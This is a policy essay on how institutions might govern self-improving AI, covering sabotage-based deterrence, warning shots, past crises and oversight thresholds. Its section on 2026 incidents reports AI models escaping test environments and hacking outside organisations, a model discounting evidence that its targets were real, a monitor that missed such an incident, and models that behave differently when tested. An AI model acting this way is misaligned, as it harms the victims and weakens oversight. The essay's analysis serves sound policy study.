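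*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy that relies on threats instead of a treaty. Its three parts are nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. The United States would keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states while building up its own industry. Countries would deter each other by threatening sabotage. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, they could steal its plans, disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

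In the first payoff table, a credible threat of sabotage could cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The threat would not require trust, and in their view countries can already carry it out.

But deterrence works only if each country can tell roughly what the others are doing. A missile launch is easy to detect, but AI that improves itself may get better for months without anyone outside the company noticing. A country could wait for proof until it was too late to act, or start a war over a false alarm. Deterrence could also fail if sabotage became a normal part of the competition instead of a threat that prevented it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found this in a simple model of the American and Chinese race, where cooperation gave the highest economic growth but each side's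 best strategy was to sabotage the other.

Countries need much of the same information to carry out sabotage as to verify a treaty. A country that cannot see into its rival's data centres will find it equally hard to know when to strike and whether the rival is keeping a promise.

### The case against slowing down

If only careful developers slowed down, the least cautious ones could catch up, which Anthropic accepts could leave everyone less safe. Suppose a company that spends heavily on safety is six months ahead of one that spends almost nothing. If the careful company pauses for a year, the careless one will be six months ahead, and its models may set the standard that others have to match.

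People could also die because of a delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI led to treatments that prevented just 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths.

Even a loss that large could be justified. With more than eight billion people alive, a slowdown that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save over 80 million lives on average. Slowing frontier AI research might also delay new medicines by less time than it delayed the research, since people could keep using existing models to look for drugs and clinical trials would take as long as before. But the estimate of lives saved assumes that a slowdown reduces the risk. If it let a reckless developer win, it could raise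 the risk instead, and each added percentage point would mean over 80 million more deaths on average.

Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention might mainly protect today's leading firms and their profits. A limit on the speed of progress would benefit a company already in the lead, and Amodei's proposals would apply to any newcomer that caught up. A rule that benefits a company can still make the public safer, but the company's interest in it is a good reason to have someone else write the details.

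How much a country can slow down alone depends partly on how far ahead it is. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume, but no faster than needed to stay ahead.

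Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while talking to it about safety. The restrictions may give American companies more time to be careful. But Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI, so Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether a slowdown is meant to make everyone safer or to keep China behind.

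## Do crises and accidents make institutions act in time?

Congress argued about oil spills for 14 years without passing a law. Then, in March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, and 17 months later the Oil Pollution Act became law. Many people who worry about AI think governments will need a similar jolt, and they hope for a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that could prompt action against a larger danger. In 2026 AI models from several companies broke into real organisations' computers, which gives an early indication of how well warning shots might work.

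### Why an alarm sometimes leads to a law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied when oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents change policy. He calls them potential "focusing events". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines such an event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often tried to widen or contain the issue.

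In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that a debate produces a law only when three things come together: a problem that people are paying attention to, a workable solution, and politicians with the motive and opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called the short period when all three are present a policy window. The solution usually has to exist before the window opens. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a response from scratch, and most windows close unused.

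After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, television showed oil-soaked birds, Congress had years of draft bills to work from, and few politicians wanted to defend the oil company. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to invisible harm and already polarised politics. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, because rival groups rush to promote their own explanations and remedies.

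Birkland has called the original theory "rather mechanistic" and now thinks the effects of an event depend much more on circumstances. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events rarely created an opportunity for policy change, and that experience of a problem had to build up first. They warn that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned anything, since many just give more money to existing programmes.

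Self-improving AI is unlikely to produce a focusing event by itself. If a company's research became five times as fast, the speedup itself would cause no visible disaster. The evidence would resemble METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Kingdon called this kind of evidence an indicator, and thought indicators usually need "a little push" from a crisis before politicians notice them.

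### Four earlier crises

The table compares how long institutions took to respond to four famous dangers.

| Danger | Alarming event | Early response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol signed, September 1987 (28 months) | Protocol in force, January 1989 (3 years 7 months) |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, August 1945 | American plan for international control, June 1946 (10 months), which failed | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 (24 years 7 months) |
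| COVID-19 | Scientists publish the virus's genome, January 2020 | First authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, December 2020 (11 months) | Countries adopt a pandemic agreement, May 2025 (5 years 4 months) |
| Financial crisis | Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | US bank rescue law, October 2008 (18 days) | Dodd-Frank Act reforms US finance, July 2010 (22 months) |

The length of these lags depends on the starting date. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after their warning. Markets for mortgage investments began to freeze in August 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed.

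Diplomats had been working on the ozone problem for years before British scientists reported the ozone hole, and had signed a framework convention two months before that report. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. DuPont, the largest, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The science was not yet fully settled. Some of the best evidence that CFCs caused the hole came from research flights over Antarctica in the same weeks that diplomats were finishing the treaty. Countries at first agreed only to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century, and later tightened the limits into a phase-out.

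The first attempt to control nuclear weapons collapsed within months, even though the harm was obvious, the physics was not in dispute and only two governments really mattered. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. An international authority would have controlled the materials and processes needed to make bombs, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up enforcement afterward. The Americans would not give up their bombs without controls, and the Soviets would not give up their veto. On December 31, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

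The United States and the Soviet Union might not have agreed even on a better plan than the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up that effort. Soviet diplomats did add international inspection to their proposals in November 1946, partly because a scientific adviser had warned that opposing it made their position look weak. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

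The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 produced quicker results. Ten months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The two superpowers also set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. Both measures were useful, and neither required any country to give up weapons.

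The COVID-19 vaccines came quickly because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. Moderna and US government researchers chose the design of their vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and most of the next 11 months went into testing and manufacturing. Governments ordered doses before they knew which vaccines would work. Countries had much less consistent success containing the virus. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and recorded about 25 deaths that year. Britain, with about 13 times as many people, recorded more than 70,000.

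Even COVID-19 did not make governments prepare well for the next pandemic. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts its toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths and finds surprisingly little investment since in obvious protections such as stockpiled masks and cleaner indoor air. The pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, and countries postponed the rules for sharing virus samples.

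The American bank rescue was the fastest response. On September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the first version of the bill, and the Dow Jones share index fell about 7% that day. The House passed a revised version four days later. Treasury officials had already drafted a rescue plan, called "Break the Glass", in April. Reform slowed once the panic was over. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but banks did not have to comply fully with one of its best-known rules, a limit on trading for their own profit, until July 2015.

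Most of these responses would be slow compared with AI progress. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow 128-fold in that time, and nearly 1,900-fold in the time the protocol took to come into force.

### How many of these advantages does AI have?

AI development has few key players, as CFC production did. But the nuclear case shows that even two governments can easily fail to cooperate if each wants the dangerous technology for itself.

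AI has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well with another coolant, so its manufacturer can obey a ban and stay in business, but a company that gives up automated research loses the speed that made automation attractive.

Existing institutions made a large difference after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986. Five months after the explosion, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on emergency assistance. The IAEA could move quickly because it already had the Soviet Union as a member, staff who knew both nuclear engineering and treaty law, and guidelines on the same subjects that it had published a year or two earlier. The network of AI safety institutes has some of the technical knowledge but no comparable power to bring governments together and draft a treaty.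 The conventions were also fairly modest, since they required countries to warn one another about accidents but not to build safer reactors.

Scientists and forecasters don't agree on how dangerous self-improving AI is or how soon it could become dangerous. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on experiments in which people contribute money to a common pool to avert a shared disaster. When players don't know how much the pool needs, cooperation collapses, even though they want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Nobody knows where the equivalent threshold lies for automated research. The Montreal Protocol is encouraging because countries signed it before the science was complete, but they were asking only a few industries to replace a chemical.

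Mengesha also argues that regulators of nuclear power and disease built trust over decades by dealing with one incident after another. With AI, the harm could be greater and the time to respond shorter, so learning this way may be too dangerous or too slow.

### The break-ins of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. The company had called the police without knowing who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models that had escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but did limited damage, and that many people called it a "warning shot".

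Similar incidents had happened earlier, but this was the first that the public heard about. The table shows when models entered outside systems and when the companies or governments involved disclosed it. Most of the dates come from *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026).

| Company | Date of incident | What the models entered | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
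| Anthropic | January | Outside organisations' systems | September 9 | About 8 months |
| Anthropic | From April | Three organisations | July 30 | Up to 4 months |
| Google | May | Three companies | September 18 | About 4 months |
| OpenAI | June 18 | An Australian health statistics portal | September 24 | 14 weeks |
| OpenAI | By mid-July | Hugging Face | July 21 | At least 5 days |

Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. A day earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

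Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two victims the company had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic hadn't noticed either, until it went looking. Most of these incidents went unnoticed for months, even though the companies had records of everything their models did. The harm was of a familiar kind, and in principle someone only had to read the records to find it. A gradual loss of human control over research would be much harder to spot.

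### What followed from them

The companies' reactions are the clearest case of cause and effect. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, citing that announcement as the reason. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, had identified the three incidents by the next day, and told its testing partner and the victims on July 27. On July 30 it disclosed a fault in a test environment run by an outside firm, Irregular. The same fault led to the incident that Meta disclosed a week later. Google, by contrast, confirmed its incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. On September 26, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, it paused the training of its most advanced models.

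Members of Congress also moved quickly. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that was out of its developer's control and threatened lives or the economy. The bill was plausibly a response to the Hugging Face attack, since it dealt with that kind of event and came two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

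Other proposals began before OpenAI disclosed the attack in July. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, cited the attack as a reason for the National Security Agency to test powerful models, but he had proposed such tests before the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, grew out of a June draft. Both fit Kingdon's idea of solutions waiting for a problem. The disclosure also did not cause the June executive order, which preceded it, or the European Commission's new powers, which began on August 2 because legislators had set that date in 2024.

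Several later events followed the incidents, but the timing is weak evidence that the incidents caused them. AI company employees published their letter on pacing a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but a letter with more than a thousand signatures probably took longer than that to organise. The September call for binding safeguards, which AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) attributes to leaders of more than 20 countries, came after two months of news about break-ins, and the White House accord followed eight days later. The incidents may well have contributed, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and METR's work there were also drawing attention to AI risk in those months.

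Congress struggled to find out what had happened. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on July 31. Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to the company asking it to release its logs and answer basic questions by August 24, including when the test began and when OpenAI first learned of the attack (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied a week late and did not release the logs, and Casar's office called the reply insufficient in a second letter. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the June incident.

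On September 30, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said Sam Altman had declined to appear. Hawley wanted to make developers pay for damage their models cause, but the senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, a nonprofit had sued OpenAI in California, seeking a court order to keep its agents out of other people's computers.

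By early December, four and a half months after the disclosure, Congress had passed none of these bills. In Kingdon's terms, it had a problem and plenty of proposed solutions, but the politics did not favor action. An election was close, the White House was only "monitoring" the incident, and the dispute over state laws was as bitter as before. The comparison with the bank rescue is a little unfair, though, because nobody lost a house or a job when a model broke into Hugging Face. Congress also took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so it may still pass one here.

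If the incidents do lead institutions to act, the response may not deal with AI self-improvement. The incidents gave companies good reasons to seal off their test environments and Congress reasons to want an off switch. Neither measure would let a government find out how much of the next model an AI had designed.

### If a larger warning came

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious but survivable AI accident happens once a year on average, that each has a one-in-five chance of prompting an adequate response, and that the response takes two years to work. If the damage becomes irreversible after three years, only accidents in the first year can prompt an adequate response in time, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Cutting the response lag to six months raises that chance to 39%. If better preparation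 also raised each accident's chance of prompting an adequate response to one in two, the overall chance would be 71%.

There might also be no useful warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what an event would have to do to serve as one: happen in time, shock people, come suddenly, surprise those who had doubted the danger, be clearly caused by AI, and turn people against further AI development. An engineered pandemic would shock people, but scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and proving that an AI had helped design a virus could be even harder. Afterwards, governments might want more AI for medical research. The essay was written to persuade people not to wait for a warning, and its criteria are demanding. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, led to a useful law without turning many people against oil.

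People can also misread a warning. A reader's comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's remark that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same event can look to one person like a sign of disaster and to another like an easily fixed bug. The post itself argues that people must already understand the danger to recognise a disaster as a warning.

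Anthropic at first misread its own incidents, describing them in July as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and in its written reasoning, Claude repeatedly described the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew its July judgement. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

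Part of the new evidence came from an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its incident and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The researchers found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what it was doing.

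The correction took six weeks. The remedy depends on which interpretation is right. A company can fix a badly configured test by disconnecting a cable, but if the problem was the model, the company has to change how it trains its models. Anthropic could not find a single root cause. One of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) makes a related complaint, that companies tend to retrain a misbehaving model without finding out exactly what went wrong.

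People can get used to alarms. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Public attention to hurricanes fell significantly during the pandemic and did not recover afterward. The storms differed in size and in where they struck, so other explanations are possible. Something similar may be happening with AI. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Hardly anyone noticed, though the essay presents it as a more important warning than the Hugging Face attack.

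Even a disaster that everyone notices can lead to bad policy. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 without enough lifeboats, the United States passed a law in 1915 that required ships to carry more lifeboats. That July the *Eastland*, a top-heavy passenger steamer that had just taken on extra boats and rafts, rolled over at its dock in Chicago and killed 844 people. The ship had been unstable for years, but the added weight made it less stable.

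Lawmakers could make a similar mistake with AI. Most of the break-ins happened during tests companies run to find out how dangerous their models are. If a law punished companies for every accident during a test, they might run fewer tests or look less carefully at the results. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs that nobody had required it to search. Lawmakers could avoid discouraging such searches by punishing concealment more severely than accidents. A large attack by a foreign government's AI would carry a different danger, because it might convince politicians that their own country had to develop AI faster.

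*Preparing for a warning shot* treats this uncertainty as a reason to prepare, because people who have thought about the lessons beforehand may be able to influence which ones governments draw. Some advocates were already trying to do this in an open letter on July 29, 2026, when Public Citizen (2026) told Congress that it had a "narrowing window" to act before a worse disaster.

### Do people really sleepwalk into disaster?

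The researcher Stefan Schubert thinks we often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Schubert calls this "sleepwalk bias" and suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people who want to prevent a disaster often predict it as if nobody will act. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a revolution, but in many countries they brought in pensions, factory laws and votes for workers.

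The year 2000 computer problem is another of Schubert's examples. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some countries that did much less also had few failures, so some of the spending may have been unnecessary. The problem was also easier to address than most, because everyone knew the deadline, programmers knew how to fix it, and a bank that repaired its computers did not fall behind banks that hadn't.

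Schubert doesn't claim that people always respond to dangers in time, and thinks they are less likely to do so when a danger is hard to observe or do anything about. Self-improving AI may be both. Even so, forecasts that assume governments and companies will never change course deserve some scepticism. *Warning shots* argues that it may not take a catastrophe to make institutions act, because concern about AI has grown very quickly since the start of 2026 and smaller incidents can add to it. In 2025, few people would have expected the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to ask the UN Security Council to restrain their industry.

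Lists of examples can't settle this argument because they favor memorable cases, such as the ozone treaty, which worked, and the sinking of the *Titanic*, which killed so many people. A fair test would start with all the dangers that people warned about, including those that came to nothing, and count how often institutions acted, but nobody has such a list. The biggest shock is also not always the one that leads to new rules, as Simon MacDougall, an executive at the data company ZoomInfo, observed at a conference in Dublin in 2026 (reported in IAPP's *AI risks are here*, 2026).

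Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) came closer to a fair test in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They examined whether, among 85 countries, those with more frequent or more severe floods, storms and other natural disasters between 2007 and 2011 had improved their disaster policies more by 2015. They compared each country's disasters with its own long-term average and accounted for national income and initial policies. Worse disasters were not associated with greater policy improvements, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative.

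Governments rated their own progress on a scale from 1 to 5, and some may have rated themselves too highly. Floods and storms are also familiar, so they may teach governments less than a new kind of disaster would. Still, the researchers did not choose countries by how they had responded, so the study avoids the main problem with famous cases. Chile and Japan both suffered disasters that were unusually deadly by their own standards. Chile's average score then rose by 0.85 points, while Japan's hardly changed, perhaps because Japan was already well prepared. By the end of the period, 63 of the 85 countries reported better policies, including many without an unusually bad disaster.

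## What can slow institutions prepare in advance, and what could go wrong?

A government that prepares before any disaster has to guess what the danger will look like. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

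Leaded petrol followed this course. American filling stations began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Several scientists warned that it would poison people, but in 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. By the 1970s the evidence of harm was strong, but refineries and tens of millions of cars relied on leaded fuel. The United States did not end its sale for road vehicles until 1996.

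Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would help much. He thought governments should prefer decisions they can easily reverse and keep looking for signs that they were wrong.

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe adds a drawback to acting early, because a bad rule can become as entrenched as a bad technology. They also report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Waiting for better evidence may therefore help officials less than Collingridge assumed, because tests may become less informative in the meantime.

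### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Officials can avoid part of the dilemma by deciding in advance how they will respond to a particular event. Under a rule of this kind, American stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and end trading for the day if it falls 20%. They halted trading on four days in March 2020, and nobody had to argue about whether the panic was bad enough to stop or when to start again.

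People who disagree about a danger can sometimes agree on such a rule. Someone who is sure that AI will never make research five times as fast should expect that a rule triggered only at that speed will never apply. Fist and colleagues think concrete thresholds could produce compromises for this reason.

In their version of pacing, the government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing out of that research. The company could use those resources to serve customers and develop new applications, or to make AI research safer and help society withstand its results. Models might still improve much faster than they do today.

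Fist and colleagues give examples of possible thresholds without recommending any. One is a set rate of improvement between models. Others are an AI system finding a practical way to break a widely used encryption method, and a series of incidents in which misbehaving models do more than a set amount of harm. If a threshold were crossed, officials would only have to consider moving resources. This leaves them room to use their judgement, but they might still be deliberating when it is too late to act.

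### A threshold worked through

Anthropic's definition of "dramatic acceleration" could serve as such a threshold. Cotra explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

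A government that adopted the same threshold would need someone to measure progress, and the company's judgement would not be enough. The staff survey behind Anthropic's February conclusion covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), and the company relied on it because its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. Outside assessors could work inside each company, as METR did in the autumn, and report to a government agency every three months.

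The assessors' estimate would be uncertain, so the rule has to specify how confident they must be. METR's estimate of 1.9, for example, had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The table shows how much the required confidence matters if future intervals have the same proportions.

| The rule applies when | Central estimate needed | Result with METR's estimate of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The interval includes 2 or more | About 1.4 | Applies |
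| The central estimate is at least 2 | 2.0 | Does not apply |
| The whole interval is above 2 | About 2.5 | Does not apply |

A government could require monthly measurements, which are fairly cheap, once the easiest of these conditions is met, and move resources once the middle one is met. If it insisted on near-certainty, it would in effect raise the threshold from 2 to 2.5.

The agency would then have to decide how much computing to move. In Cotra's model, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour and of computing for experiments. A company could halve that progress by cutting its computing for experiments by three-quarters, or by cutting both that computing and labour by half. A company with 100,000 chips running its experiments and research agents might move 25,000 to serving customers and 25,000 to looking for hidden flaws in its models. The limit would have to cover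 all the company's models, since OpenAI's restrictions on Astra mostly moved work to other models.

Ending the measure is difficult because a limit that works will slow research to below the threshold. If the agency lifted the limit whenever that happened, research would speed up again and the agency would have to bring the limit back.

A better rule would end the measure when the company showed that it could still correct its AI systems. Assessors could secretly plant 100 faults in the agents' work and require the company's staff and monitors to find at least 90 within a week. A company that catches only 80% of such faults on average would pass less than 1% of the time. The planted faults might be easier to find than those a capable model hid on purpose, so the assessors would need to keep inventing new ones. The measure could also lapse after six months unless the agency published its reasons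 for renewing it. These numbers are arbitrary, but officials have more time to debate them now than they would in an emergency.

### Which preparations are worth making now?

A low-regret policy is one a government would not much regret if the danger turned out to be small. Fist and colleagues set five criteria for such policies. A measure should apply only to AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves harmless. It should not put careful companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage, or create a regulator that is likely to be misused.

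A ban on new data centres fails the first two tests, because hospitals and schools use data centres too. A pause by one country fails the fourth test if it lets a less careful rival catch up. Protection for whistleblowers and research on verification do well on all five. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification.

However, the criteria favor measures that don't stop anyone from doing anything. Many low-regret measures have few downsides for that reason. Even if Congress passed every reporting and whistleblower bill before it, companies could keep automating research at the same speed.

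Whether the cheap measures are enough depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units. A cheap measure costs 1 unit and prevents 1% of the damage, while a strict one costs 20 and prevents 10%. If the chance of disaster is 15%, the cheap measure is worth having because it saves 1.5 units on average, but the strict one saves only 15, which is less than it costs. Above a chance of about 21%, the strict measure is the better choice. Someone who thinks the danger is that likely can reasonably consider a low-regret programme too weak.

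### Agreeing on procedures before a crisis

Mengesha points out that AI companies' safety policies set out what each company will do if a model becomes too dangerous, but provide no shared plan for governments, rival developers, cloud providers and power companies. The policies also deal with hazards one at a time. A model that copied itself out of a company's computers but failed to improve itself might not fit any of their categories, and the people who had to respond might never have spoken to one another before.

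Older fields have ways to prevent this. Nuclear regulators rate events on a shared scale from 0 to 7, so an official in another country knows roughly what "level 5" means. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. In the United States, each essential sector, such as water or energy, has a designated agency that meets regularly with the sector's companies.

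These arrangements spread information faster than they prompt action. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 and took a month to raise the rating to 7. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, but many governments did little until March.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. A public authority would keep a list of possible crises, and companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their plans for each one, including what would make them act and what resources they would use. The authority would look for gaps, such as two agencies that each expected the other to call the company. Firms might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. The simplest version needs only scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. A group of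 companies or a pair of countries could start one without waiting for a global agreement.

Mengesha recognises that organisations might file plans they could not carry out, or mistake filing a plan for being ready. This happened before Hurricane Katrina. In July 2004 American officials held an exercise about a major hurricane hitting New Orleans, but they had not finished the plans it was meant to produce when Katrina struck 13 months later.

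Some responses may have to happen without a meeting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to control it. Automatic circuit breakers would deal with accidents, while people would respond to a hostile system in escalating steps. The circuit breakers would need a way to detect accidents, and the companies' own monitoring often failed to detect the break-ins of 2026.

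There is still no consensus on what should trigger these procedures for self-improving AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but not on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. It is working with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies on thresholds and on who should be told of a warning.

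Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Basing thresholds on configurations could avoid some of the difficulty of measuring speed. For example, a rule might apply whenever the same model produces its successor's training data and grades the result, with no independent check. Inspectors could look for that arrangement without first collecting a year of benchmark scores.

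### Private inspectors

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that officials could write good technical standards for AI research and thinks they might make safety worse. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he proposes that private organisations check whether companies do what their own safety policies promise. California's SB 53 has no way to verify this in advance. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, an advocacy group accused the company of breaking that law. There was no trusted body to settle the dispute, so people argued about it online.

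Ball uses the financial audit as a model, which costs American public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average. An insurer could require similar checks before covering an AI company's legal liability. This would not need a new law, so it appeals to people who don't expect Congress to act.

Ball, who advises a verification institute and owns a small stake in an AI insurance company, acknowledges that the inspectors could become too friendly with the industry or that the checks could turn into box-ticking. The history of auditing partly supports both the hope and the worry. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001.

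An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen half of the factories they studied, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. The auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

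A government could assign AI inspectors in the same way, even if it didn't know how to write technical standards. Rechecking the inspectors' work would be harder, because smoke is easier to measure than a company's control over its research agents. But a company could no longer choose the most lenient inspector.

### How thresholds fail

Companies can get round a threshold without breaking the rules. Volkswagen cheated by selling about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI company might have less need to cheat, because whether it crosses a threshold depends so much on which tasks count as research and which model counts as new. Its models could also detect a test and behave differently, even if nobody at the company wanted them to.

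A threshold can encourage what it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading when the market fell by 5% and again at 7%. As prices approached the limits, traders hurried to sell before they lost the chance. The exchanges closed early on two of the first four days, and the government suspended the rule. An AI company close to a limit on automated research might likewise rush to run its riskiest experiments before it reaches the limit.

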